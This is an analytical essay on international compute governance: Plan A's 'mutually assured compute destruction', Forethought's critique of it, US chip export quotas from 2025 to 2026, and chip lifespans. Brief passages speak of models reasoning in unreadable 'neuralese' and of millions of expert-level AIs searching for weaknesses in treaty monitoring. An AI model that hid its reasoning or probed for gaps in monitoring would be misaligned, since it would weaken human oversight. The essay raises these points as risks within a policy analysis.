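Plan A restricts software progress but lets hardware expand. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the growth rates in a footnote to its critique, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. From 2030 to 2033, the world's computing power grows fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude), about twice the recent multiple of 2.6. From 2034 it grows by 26% to 100% a year.

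The authors want more chips partly because they consider hardware a safer source of progress than new algorithms. With plenty of computing power, a company can run a very large model that reasons in readable text. With less, it may be tempted to use a smaller one that reasons in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. In the story, the two governments pause in the mid-2030s at models about as capable as the best human experts, and large numbers of those models then work on how to make superintelligence safe. The growth also pays for a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033.

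Growth should also help to hold the agreement together. Alexander expects a deal that does nothing for decades to fall apart, and notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Other countries can receive data centres and access to the models in return for following the rules, and China gets a chance to catch up. Forethought gives the shares of the world's computing power in the scenario:

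| | United States | China | Other countries | United States to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 to 1 |
| In 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 to 1 |

The ratio between countries' computing capacity can fall without anyone giving up a chip, because new capacity soon outweighs the old. Suppose the world has 100 units before the deal, including 80 in the United States and 8 in China. Suppose the total then grows 10,000-fold by 2040, when the United States has 350,000 units and China 200,000. The United States would go from having 10 times China's capacity to 1.75 times, although the gap would grow from 72 units to 150,000. The original 100 units would be a ten-thousandth of the total.

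Each country also keeps a reserve in "cold storage". The reserves are in the same ratio as the division before the deal, 80 to 8 to 12, and matter only if the deal breaks down.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Growing capacity is dangerous because the two countries could halt on the brink of an intelligence explosion, spend several years building data centres, then fall out and race with far more computing power than they had when they stopped. Kokotajlo accepts this. In the 80,000 Hours interview he puts the increase at one or perhaps two orders of magnitude, and says the plan should return everyone to roughly their earlier position if the agreement fails.

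The mechanism is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States builds its new data centres in a place such as Mongolia, within easy reach of China's armed forces, and China builds its own in a place such as Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government, and stop working without them. If China detects an American breach, it stops sending the messages and destroys the data centres, and the United States can respond to a Chinese breach in the same way. The data centres are in third countries so that an attack would not fall on either power's territory. The hope is that, with few people at the sites, one side could destroy them without bloodshed or starting a world war.

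In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi calls this a version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), an earlier idea in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Unlike MAIM, Plan A writes the threat into the agreement and places the targets where the other side can hit them.

Once both sides have carried out the threat, only the cold-storage reserves remain, and the United States is again ten times as strong as China. Plan A thus divides new capacity fairly evenly but makes it easy to destroy. It keeps old chips in reserve, which preserves each side's original advantage or disadvantage.

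### Forethought's objection

Forethought compares the new data centres to dry tinder piled up inside a city while a fire burns at the gates. Its calculation rests on the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If computing power has grown by a factor of *C*, the explosion speeds up by a factor of 5 raised to the power log₁₀ *C*. For an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030, this gives:

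| If the deal collapses in | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Speed-up | The year shrinks to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | about 100-fold | 25 times | about 15 days |
| 2040 | about 10,000-fold | about 600 times | less than a day |

Software adds to the problem. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms if they publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once. The number of companies and countries able to start an intelligence explosion also grows during the 2030s. A government that feared a rival might start one within a week would be tempted to start its own first.

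How much this matters depends on how bad the alternative is. If an uncontrolled race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion altogether, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A could create a new danger.

The later figures are probably too high. A reader who commented on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some research takes a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips will not make the result come sooner. The estimate partly allows for this, since ten times the computing power gives only five times the speed. But it assumes that each further tenfold increase gives the same gain, up to 10,000-fold, although waiting would surely take up a growing share of the remaining time. The figure of 25 requires much less extrapolation, and even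 if the true number is 10, the explosion would be over in about five weeks.

The paper's main reply is that mutually assured compute destruction was designed for exactly this case. If it works, the extra computing power is destroyed before anyone can use it. Forethought has three doubts about whether it would work.

Monitoring might not detect a breach quickly enough. If discovery took several days, the breach might already have succeeded, or the cheating country might have copied its models to another site before it lost its data centres. It could also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Even after detecting the breach, the victim might not be able to destroy the data centres fast enough, since the cheater might have disabled the shutdown mechanism in advance and flown in troops to defend the sites. Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces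 well away from its own data centres. The arrangement gets harder with more than two powers because some European data centres, for example, would have to be within China's reach and others within America's.

Forethought worries most that governments would decide not to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects to be hit in return. Here the strike on a cheater's data centres is the punishment, and a government might hold back for fear of losing its own data centres in return. The strike would also have to destroy far more than chips. A cheater that kept its chip factories could rebuild quickly, and one that kept its robots could rebuild the factories, so the plan confines both to zones that the other side can destroy as well. By the late 2030s, these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy.

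The shares in cold storage make this problem worse for China than for the United States. If the United States cheats, China starts at a disadvantage of 1.75 to 1, which would grow to 10 to 1 if it destroyed the data centres and lost its own. The United States would improve its relative position by doing the same to China, so its threat is more believable than China's, although the plan needs both. Larger reserves for China would fix the imbalance, but then the United States could no longer count on returning to its old lead. A Chinese government that feared superintelligence enough might strike anyway, but it would have to stay that afraid for a decade.

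Forethought would instead prefer to start by halting the construction of chips and chip factories and letting software advance slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could allow more chips later, whereas it would be much harder to demolish data centres that were already earning money. The main drawback is that governments would have to rely on software advances, which is probably more dangerous. Software is also easier to steal than a data centre, so the missing 1.5% of chips would become more useful to a secret project. Forethought isn't certain which route is safer and is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

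It also objects to how much the plan helps China, which ends up with far more chips and free access to American algorithms. These gains give China a good reason to sign, but if the deal then failed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is now.

The AI Futures Project does not claim that Plan A settles the matter. A commenter on its announcement proposed a variant that would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve, and thought it could gain 15 to 30 years. A reply, apparently from the project's side, ranked this among about five plans that could compete with Plan A. The project also wrote that Plan S, a much longer halt, "might even be better than Plan A". According to 80,000 Hours, the project gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees a risk of total catastrophe of around 15% even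 if it does. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

### Would monitoring require a surveillance state?

Other critics argue that governments could track every AI chip only by building an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the rules would apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres, which would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and data centres would have to publish basic facts about their training runs.

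He compares this to American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, inspectors visit, and a database records each sale. Doctors and patients find the system irritating and sometimes can't get the drugs, but it hasn't turned the country into a dictatorship, and a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14. Chips should be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories. He guesses that the rules would add a few percent to the price of chips and raise the industry's regulatory burden from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile. MIRI's researchers cite similar precedents, including the requirement that federal inspectors be present before an American slaughterhouse can operate.

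Ordinary phones and laptops would stay outside the system. By the plan's estimate, training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together, and no government could organise that in secret. Governments might have to tax consumer devices or require them to use chips that can't train AI if production were heading towards twice its present level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

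Alexander concedes that Plan A involves one substantial loss of freedom. From 2030, companies could no longer publish the weights of newly trained models, because nobody can add safeguards to a model once other people have a copy. Companies would have to publish their methods instead, so that others with enough chips could build something comparable. He fears that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without the requirement to publish methods.

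His comparison is persuasive for Plan A's factories and data centres but less so for MIRI's draft, which would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues estimate that between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and propose checking on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They admit that a government could abuse such powers, but think the present race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

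The medicines comparison also leaves out the role of a foreign government. An American drug inspector works for the United States, but Plan A would eventually let China stop the chips in American data centres at any time. A hospital that ran its software there could lose its computing power because of a dispute that didn't involve it.

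## How American chip export quotas treated installed computing power

The United States already claims a weaker form of this power over chips in other countries. American export law covers advanced chips made in the United States and many made abroad with American technology, so the government can attach conditions to sales almost anywhere. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued three rules that set numerical limits on how much computing power foreign buyers could have.

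In each case one supplier imposed limits on its customers without needing China or any other buyer to agree. The rules therefore show how a government can count chips, but not what limits rivals would agree to.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025, a few days before it left office. The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips fairly freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to refuse export licences. All other countries formed a middle group subject to quotas.

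The rule reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) gave each middle-group country a quota of 790 million units of Total Processing Performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Once a country had used its quota, BIS would refuse further applications. A country whose government gave the United States certain assurances could receive up to twice as much.

For this quota, BIS would count only the computing power it licensed from 2025 onwards. Under the rule, chips exported earlier "will not count toward country allocations". The rule calls the quota a "permitted cumulative installed base", which sounds like a cap on everything a country has, but the phrase seems to mean only that the 50,000 had to last three years and did not renew each January.

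The rule exempted all installed chips from its quotas. A country with 30,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 could have reached 80,000 by the end of 2027, while a country with none could have reached 50,000, leaving the gap at 30,000.

BIS also planned to count licences instead of working chips. If 5,000 of a country's new chips burned out, the paragraph on country quotas made no allowance for replacing them. Although BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives 1 January 2025 as the counting date, companies did not have to comply until 120 days after the rule was published. Many middle-group countries needed no licence before then, so the count could have missed chips they bought in the meantime.

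A country could host well over its quota of 50,000 H100-equivalents. A single buyer, counting a parent company and its subsidiaries as one, could import 1,700 a year without a licence, and according to the law firm Steptoe (2025), these did not count towards the national quota. Ten such buyers could have brought in 51,000 over three years, more than the quota. Chips for companies that BIS had approved in advance didn't count towards it either.

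### Shares of what a company owns

A company based in the first group of countries could apply to become a "universal validated end-user", which would let it build data centres in most of the world without a separate licence for each shipment. An approved company could put no more than 25% of its computing power in countries outside the first group, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

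The percentages applied to all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. A chip bought in 2023 counted as much as one bought in 2026, because the rule set no start date for counting. The percentages therefore limited a company's holdings, since BIS would compare the chips it had in one place with all the chips it owned. BIS would start every country's count at zero in January 2025, so the national quota limited only additions.

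Suppose one cloud company owns a million H100-equivalents and another owns 100,000. The first could put 70,000 in Brazil and the second 7,000. The larger company gets a larger quota because of the chips it already owns, much as Britain and the United States got larger shares in 1922 because of their existing fleets. Old chips moved to Brazil would count against the quota just as new ones would. Once the larger company had 70,000 there, it would need to add 93 chips elsewhere for every 7 more it wanted in Brazil.

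A limit of this kind can also tighten when a company does nothing abroad. If the larger company scrapped 200,000 old chips at home, 7% of its remaining stock would be 56,000, and it would be 14,000 over the limit in Brazil. It isn't clear whether the company would have had to remove the excess chips. Under the rule, a company could not "transfer or install" more than its share, and that wording may have protected chips already in place, including any installed before 2025.

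Companies based in the middle group could apply for approval one country at a time. Their limit in each country rose every quarter, reaching 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 270,000 at the end of 2026, and then rose to 320,000 for 2027. The limits applied to running totals, so a company that had reached 100,000 in 2025 could add 170,000 the next year. Chips that failed, or that the company resold or moved elsewhere, stopped counting toward the limit.

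| Who faced the limit | Limit in H100-equivalents | Chips from before 2025 | Chips that wear out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A middle-group country | About 50,000 for 2025 to 2027 | Exempt | Still used up the quota |
| An approved middle-group company, in each country | Rising to 320,000 in 2027 | No exemption in the text | Stopped counting |
| An approved first-group company | 7% of its total in any one middle-group country | Counted in its total | Presumably left its total |

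Steptoe reports that most critics thought the quotas would push undecided countries towards China and hold back American cloud companies and chipmakers. Poland and Israel resented being in the middle group. The firm also compares the roughly 0.2 gigawatts of power that 320,000 chips would use with the additional 68 gigawatts that Goldman Sachs expected AI data centres to need by 2027. This makes the quota look tighter than it was, because it compares one company's limit in one country with demand from the whole world. The limit was meant to be somewhat tight, to keep data centres in the middle group at least a year behind the leading ones.

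The quotas were never tested in practice. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which remained in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November, formally rescinded the rule effective 19 November and stated that it had "never been enforced".

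### Half of America's purchases

The second quota applied to China. On 15 January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the change covers chips with a Total Processing Performance below 21,000. These include Nvidia's H200, which has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, and AMD's MI325X.

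Exporters must first have an independent American laboratory test the chips, and must certify that the sale won't delay orders from American customers. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) reports that BIS still refuses by default if the same chips would reach China from a third country. A separate proclamation put a 25% import duty on the two chips. Since they pass through the United States for testing, the duty works as a fee on sales to China.

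The quota limits exports of a chip to China to 50% of American sales of the same chip. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, interprets this as half of what American customers have already bought. It starts from an estimate that Nvidia has sold two million H200s. If 85% of them went to the United States, American customers have bought 1.7 million and China could buy 850,000. Including AMD's chip brings China's total to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents.

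Both inputs are rough. The two million is CNAS's guess at how many of the 4.3 million chips in Nvidia's Hopper generation were H200s, and the 85% American share is based on where AI supercomputers of all types were located in early 2025. If the American share were actually 75%, the quota would be 750,000.

On CNAS's reading, the rule allows China half a chip for every H200 that an American company bought in 2024, even if the company later scraps it. Chips that China already has, whether bought, made or smuggled in, don't reduce its quota. American buyers had mostly moved on to newer chips by early 2025, so the quota should hardly grow. CNAS would expect the American lead to widen if exports stayed fixed while American computing power kept tripling each year.

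But 850,000 chips would matter a lot at first. CNAS estimates that China's own factories would produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026. The estimate averages two widely differing forecasts, and CNAS warns that production could be much higher if China obtains more high-bandwidth memory. If China has 2 million H100-equivalents and the United States has 14.4 million, adding 850,000 to China's total would cut the U.S. advantage from about 7:1 to about 5:1.

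The quota would become far more generous if BIS extended it to newer chips. CNAS estimates that it would total 2.3 million H200-equivalents if it also let China buy the equivalent of Nvidia's Hopper chips and AMD's other newly permitted chips. The bigger risk is a future rule that includes Blackwell chips, which American companies are still buying in large numbers. In the example of States A and B, suppose A buys 200 units a year and B may buy half as many. After ten years A has 3,000 and B has 1,100, so the ratio has fallen from 10:1 to 2.7:1. It would continue to approach 2:1, whatever the two sides held at the start.

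CNAS also doubts that the limit would hold. BIS can change the rule or approve sales above the threshold, so CNAS regards the limit more as a statement of current policy than as a firm constraint. It also thinks exporters would struggle to certify that sales to China won't affect American customers, since TSMC's chief executive has described the company's most advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand.

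Phillips-Robins and Tan, in AI Frontiers, say the rule could allow as many as 2 million sales, a much higher figure than CNAS gives. That would require American customers to have bought 4 million H200s, twice as many as CNAS thinks Nvidia has sold to everyone. They also cite reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million, but orders don't raise the quota.

These figures do not count deliveries, and China may have received far fewer chips than the American quota allowed. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and Chinese technology companies were told not to buy them "unless necessary". CNAS suggests that the uncertainty suited Beijing because it kept up demand for Huawei's chips and gave China something to bargain with before a summit in April.

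### The proposal to manage the total ratio

Phillips-Robins and Tan criticize the 50% rule for covering sales of only one chip. They argue that the US should protect its lead in total computing power, because a country with enough H200s can train competitive models even if newer chips exist. They accept that the Trump administration wants to export chips, and propose two limits that would let it do so without losing that lead.

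The first concerns quality. American companies could sell only chips no better than the best ones China makes in commercial quantities, currently Huawei's 910C. China couldn't raise this limit with a prototype it was unable to mass-produce. The H200 would fail the test because it has about 32% more processing power than the 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth.

The second limit would adjust the number of chips to keep the ratio of American to Chinese computing power at around 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below the estimated present ratio. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter version, in which sales would stop whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1 and resume when it rose above that.

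This is a holdings cap, since all of China's existing chips would count against it. It is also proportional, because it rises as the American stock grows. For every 8 million H100-equivalents that American companies added, China could add another million from all sources. Higher output from Huawei would use up more of that million and leave less for Nvidia to sell. That may be sensible for security, but it would frustrate anyone who wanted exports to stop Huawei from taking over the Chinese market.

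The main difficulty is finding out how much computing power China already has. The table assumes an American stock of 14.4 million H100-equivalents and shows how many more China could acquire under each target, using some of the published estimates of its current stock.

| China's stock | At 8 to 1 | At 9 to 1 | At 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million | 900,000 | 700,000 | 540,000 |
| 1.2 million | 600,000 | 400,000 | 240,000 |
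| 1.6 million | 200,000 | none | none |
| 2 million | none | none | none |

At the lowest estimate, a target of 8 to 1 would allow slightly more chips than CNAS's reading of the January rule, but at Epoch AI's estimate of 2 million, it would allow none. The estimate therefore affects the number of chips allowed more than whether the government aims for 8 to 1 or 10 to 1.

Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge that analysts would have to estimate China's installed chips, its production, its legal imports, the rate of smuggling and how long chips last. The Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis said about 800,000. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to publish an estimate each year, but Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that these agencies are not set up for commercial research and that one bad estimate would distort a whole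 year of sales. Chips sold that year would remain in use long after anyone corrected the estimate.

They think the government should decide in advance which mistake it would rather make. It should choose a cautious ratio if it mainly fears letting China catch up, and allow more if it mainly fears costing American companies harmless sales.

The administration has generally put more weight on the sales. In a BIS press release (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". President Trump cited jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers. Officials also argue that exports increase American chipmakers' market share, and that the H200 is no longer among the best chips. These are reasonable arguments for selling some chips, but they don't justify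 setting the quota at half of what Americans once bought. A ratio of total computing power is at least connected to what the government says it wants to preserve.

### Rented chips outside China

Both the January quota and the ratio proposal deal mainly with chips that enter China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and did so on a large scale after BIS dropped the diffusion rule. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies before the government acted.

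A rule BIS released on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China or other embargoed countries access to a significant amount of computing power. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of Total Processing Performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. BIS will consider applications case by case.

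The threshold limits how many of a data centre's chips Chinese companies may use without a licence, but doesn't cap how many chips the data centre may own. A data centre in Malaysia that installed 5,000 H200s in 2025 would be below the threshold if it rented 600 to Chinese companies, but would need a licence to rent them 800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the owner can't avoid the licence requirement by dividing the chips between two sites that are networked to work as one.

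Unlike the diffusion rule, the November rule covers chips already in place. If the Malaysian owner increases the number of chips it rents out from 600 to 800 in 2027, it needs permission, even though the chips haven't moved and the original sale was lawful. An owner already above the threshold when the rule appeared has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to keep serving those customers. Otherwise, BIS says, it will "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way when the rule was published had 30 days to arrive under the old terms, if they met certain conditions.

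Existing customers thus receive a grace period instead of an exemption. The threat should work best on data centres that expect to buy more American chips. Most probably do, because AI chips become outdated quickly. A company that planned to run its current chips until they failed would have less to lose.

If the owner of rented chips stops serving Chinese customers, China's usable computing power falls without anyone removing or destroying a chip. Under a quota that counted chips by location, neither the rental nor its end would change the count.

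The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can often do other work, so an owner who relied on the exemption would need to know what its customers were running. Inspectors would face the same problem on a larger scale under an international agreement to monitor chips.

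BIS has also made a much more aggressive claim about Chinese companies' past rentals of computing capacity. An October 2023 rule prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says BIS now reads those words to include renting out the chips' computing power, which would mean that the rentals had been illegal for three years. On this view there was nothing to grandfather, because companies never had the right to provide the service.

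That is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier guidance. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes guidance that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the export regulations, since the provider doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to regulate remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about earlier deployments contestable. Companies that relied on the old guidance would have a strong complaint if BIS punished them, whatever the policy's merits.

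The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), published on 1 December, also lists the United Arab Emirates, where transactions that involve only preapproved entities are exempt. None of these requirements includes a national quota like the diffusion rule's 50,000 chips.

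The rule was in force at the start of December, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be among the main points of dispute.

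## How quickly old stock loses its weight

The diffusion rule of January 2025 left earlier chips out of its national quotas, and within a year the exemption mattered much less. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, by You's estimate, so chips sold before the rule made up only a third of the total by December. People who would exempt existing chips from an international quota expect this trend to continue, and think new chips will soon outnumber old ones so heavily that negotiators can ignore the old ones.

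The claim is broadly right about a market without limits. Owners retire old chips, and production has grown so fast that the old chips still in use become a small share of the total. But a quota is supposed to slow production, and owners who can't easily buy new chips have a reason to keep their old ones.

### How retirement closes the gap

In the first version of the States A and B example, nothing wore out, and A stayed 900 units ahead under any equal production cap. Suppose instead that each state retires a share *d* of its stock every year and then adds *P* new units. A stock of *S* units becomes (1 − *d*)*S* + *P* a year later. The stock stops changing when retirements (*dS*) equal additions (*P*), which happens at *S* = *P*/*d*.

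Every year, the distance between a stock and this level shrinks by the share *d*. A stock that starts at *S*₀ therefore reaches the following size after *t* years:

*S*ₜ = *P*/*d* + (*S*₀ − *P*/*d*)(1 − *d*)ᵗ

If each state adds 200 units and retires 20% of its stock each year, both stocks tend towards *P*/*d*, which is 1,000. A stays at 1,000 because it gains and loses 200 units a year. B rises from 100 to 280 after one year, about 705 after five and 903 after ten, so A's starting advantage fades.

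The gap after *t* years is 900 × (1 − *d*)ᵗ, since *P*/*d* is the same for both states and cancels out. A bigger production allowance therefore doesn't close the gap any faster. After five years, it would be 295 units whether the allowance was 200 units a year or 50. With 50, A would fall to about 496 units and B would rise to about 201. The allowance does affect the ratio of A's stock to B's, which would be 1.4 to 1 with 200 units a year and 2.5 to 1 with 50.

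Retirement rates differ greatly between kinds of stock. In the table, stock with a lifetime of *n* years has a rate of 1/*n*, except for plutonium, whose rate is based on radioactive decay.

| Stock | Retirement rate | Time for the gap to halve | Gap after 5 years | Gap after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | 0.003% a year | 24,000 years | 900 | 900 |
| Battleships that last 20 years | 5% | 13.5 years | 696 | 539 |
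| Chips that last 8 years | 12.5% | 5.2 years | 462 | 237 |
| Chips that last 5 years | 20% | 3.1 years | 295 | 97 |
| Chips that last 3 years | 33% | 1.7 years | 119 | 16 |

A constant rate is a simplification because owners tend to retire equipment in batches. If A and B had bought all their units in the same year and each unit lasted exactly five years, the gap would stay at 900 for five years and then disappear.

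The formula also assumes that replacements use up a state's allowance. Under the Washington Naval Treaty they didn't, because a navy could replace a battleship after 20 years within its own ceiling. The ageing of the fleets therefore did not narrow the ratio. A chip quota could easily have the same result. Scher and colleagues would leave room for replacements under any production limit, but don't specify who would receive them. If each owner could replace whatever it retired, A would keep its 1,000 units indefinitely.

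### Chips rarely wear out

Much of the public argument about how long AI chips last relies on a failure rate of 9% a year, which SpaceDaily, for example, attributes to a Meta study. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces the number to Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, Meta recorded 148 unplanned stoppages from faulty chips and 72 from faulty memory, which works out at about nine a year for every hundred chips. But Meta was counting interruptions to the job, and after most memory errors the chip works again once the operator restarts it.

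Replacements are much rarer. At Delta, an American academic computing cluster, operators replaced six chips in total among 448 A100s (the H100's predecessor, released in 2020) over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Zeoli puts the rates at 0.36% a year for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The H100 figure must be based on only two replacements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Serious faults were also rare in a larger sample. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 of Nvidia's older V100s at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had a double-bit error, a serious memory fault.

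These chips may be a poor guide to the newest ones, which run hotter. Even the H100 draws up to 700 watts, compared with 400 for an A100, according to the chip data behind Epoch AI's sales estimates. Still, the evidence for rapid burnout is thin. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), says that technical analyses have converged on a lifespan of one to three years, but the argument that chips physically wear out that quickly relies on the opinion of one unnamed Google architect. The blogger Sean Goedecke wonders why the architect didn't give Google's actual failure rate. He also notes that Google has reported running eight-year-old chips at full utilisation, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server.

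Cloud companies eventually switch off old chips that still work. Google withdrew its last P100s in September 2026, which Zeoli counts as nine years after Nvidia launched them, and Microsoft withdrew the V100 after eight years.

### The dispute over depreciation

A company that buys a chip for $30,000 spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, so it deducts $5,000 a year from profit if it assumes a six-year life and $10,000 if it assumes three. The longer assumption makes current profits look better. SiliconANGLE reports that by 2023, before most of the spending on AI began, the three largest cloud companies had all moved to six years. In 2025 their estimates and those of their rivals diverged. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its own estimate, according to National Law Review.

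In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the big cloud companies of depreciating their chips over too many years. He thought two to three years was realistic and calculated that the companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers' four-to-six-year assumptions reflected how long they actually used the chips. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) put the economic life at only one or two years. He argued that demand for old H100s was high only because a few AI companies were using investors' money to sell computing below cost.

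The best argument that AI chips have short useful lives is based on their electricity use. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that each new generation does more work per watt. If a data centre can't get more power, an old chip uses electricity that a new one could use to earn several times as much revenue. Eventually the old chip may earn less than it costs to power and cool, even though it still works.

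So far, though, prices have risen. An H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 by August, according to Silicon Data figures in a Russian trade-press report, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). That month CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's release. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* explains that limits on power can also keep old chips in use. Many older data centres were built for air cooling and about 20 kilowatts per rack. A rack of Nvidia's recent chips draws 120 to 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so the owner would have to rebuild the hall to install one. Renting out the A100s already there is better than leaving the space empty.

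CoreWeave and Nvidia benefit if people believe that old chips keep their value. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued both sides. In March 2025, when Nvidia had new Blackwell chips to sell, he said there were "not many" circumstances in which the previous generation was fine. By October 2026, according to *Nvidia* (2026), another Russian report, he was saying that software updates had extended a chip's useful life from about four years to eight or more.

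AI chips now seem more likely to stay in service for six to eight years than for two or three, which would mean that owners retire roughly 12 to 17% of them each year. This is tentative because no H100 has been in use for much more than four years, and the high rents come from a period of shortage. Owners might scrap old chips much sooner if investors funded AI companies less generously.

Under an equal quota, a lead shrinks faster when owners retire old chips faster. Suppose the United States has 14.4 million H100-equivalents, China has 2 million, and both use equal allowances in full. The American lead of 12.4 million would fall to 4.1 million in five years if owners retired 20% of their chips a year, but only to 6.4 million if they retired 12.5%.

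A quota would also tend to lower the retirement rate, because the Princeton argument depends on owners being able to buy something better, and a strict cap would recreate the shortage of 2026. The MIRI draft would also restrict research into more efficient chips and manufacturing methods, so there might be no new generation to make the old one obsolete. Owners would then have little reason to discard a chip until it broke. At Delta's replacement rate for H100s, the gap would take 84 years to halve. That is an extreme case, since failures presumably become more common with age, but it shows how wrong a forecast based on today's retirement rates could be.

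Chips retired from commercial service may still be usable. A chip that costs too much to run for paying customers can sit in a warehouse, and a government planning a breakout could still run it because it would care much less about the electricity bill.

### New production with and without a cap

Even if no chip were ever retired, old chips would soon be a small share of an unrestricted stock. Epoch AI justifies starting its sales database in 2022 on the grounds that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the total even without retirements.

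Estimates of growth vary with the period and the chips they cover. Epoch AI once estimated 2.3-fold growth a year since 2019, but only for Nvidia's chips. In January 2026 it estimated 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 for chips from all the main designers. Its latest estimate, on its *AI chips* page, is the 2.6-fold figure. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation.

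Take a stock of 100 units that grew 2.6-fold over the past year. It was about 38 units a year ago, so last year's production was about 62. If nothing is retired, the original 100 units make up the following shares of the total:

| Rule for new production | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, with growth of 2.6-fold a year | 38% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Freeze at last year's 62 units | 62% | 35% | 25% |
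| Limit of 10 units a year | 91% | 77% | 67% |

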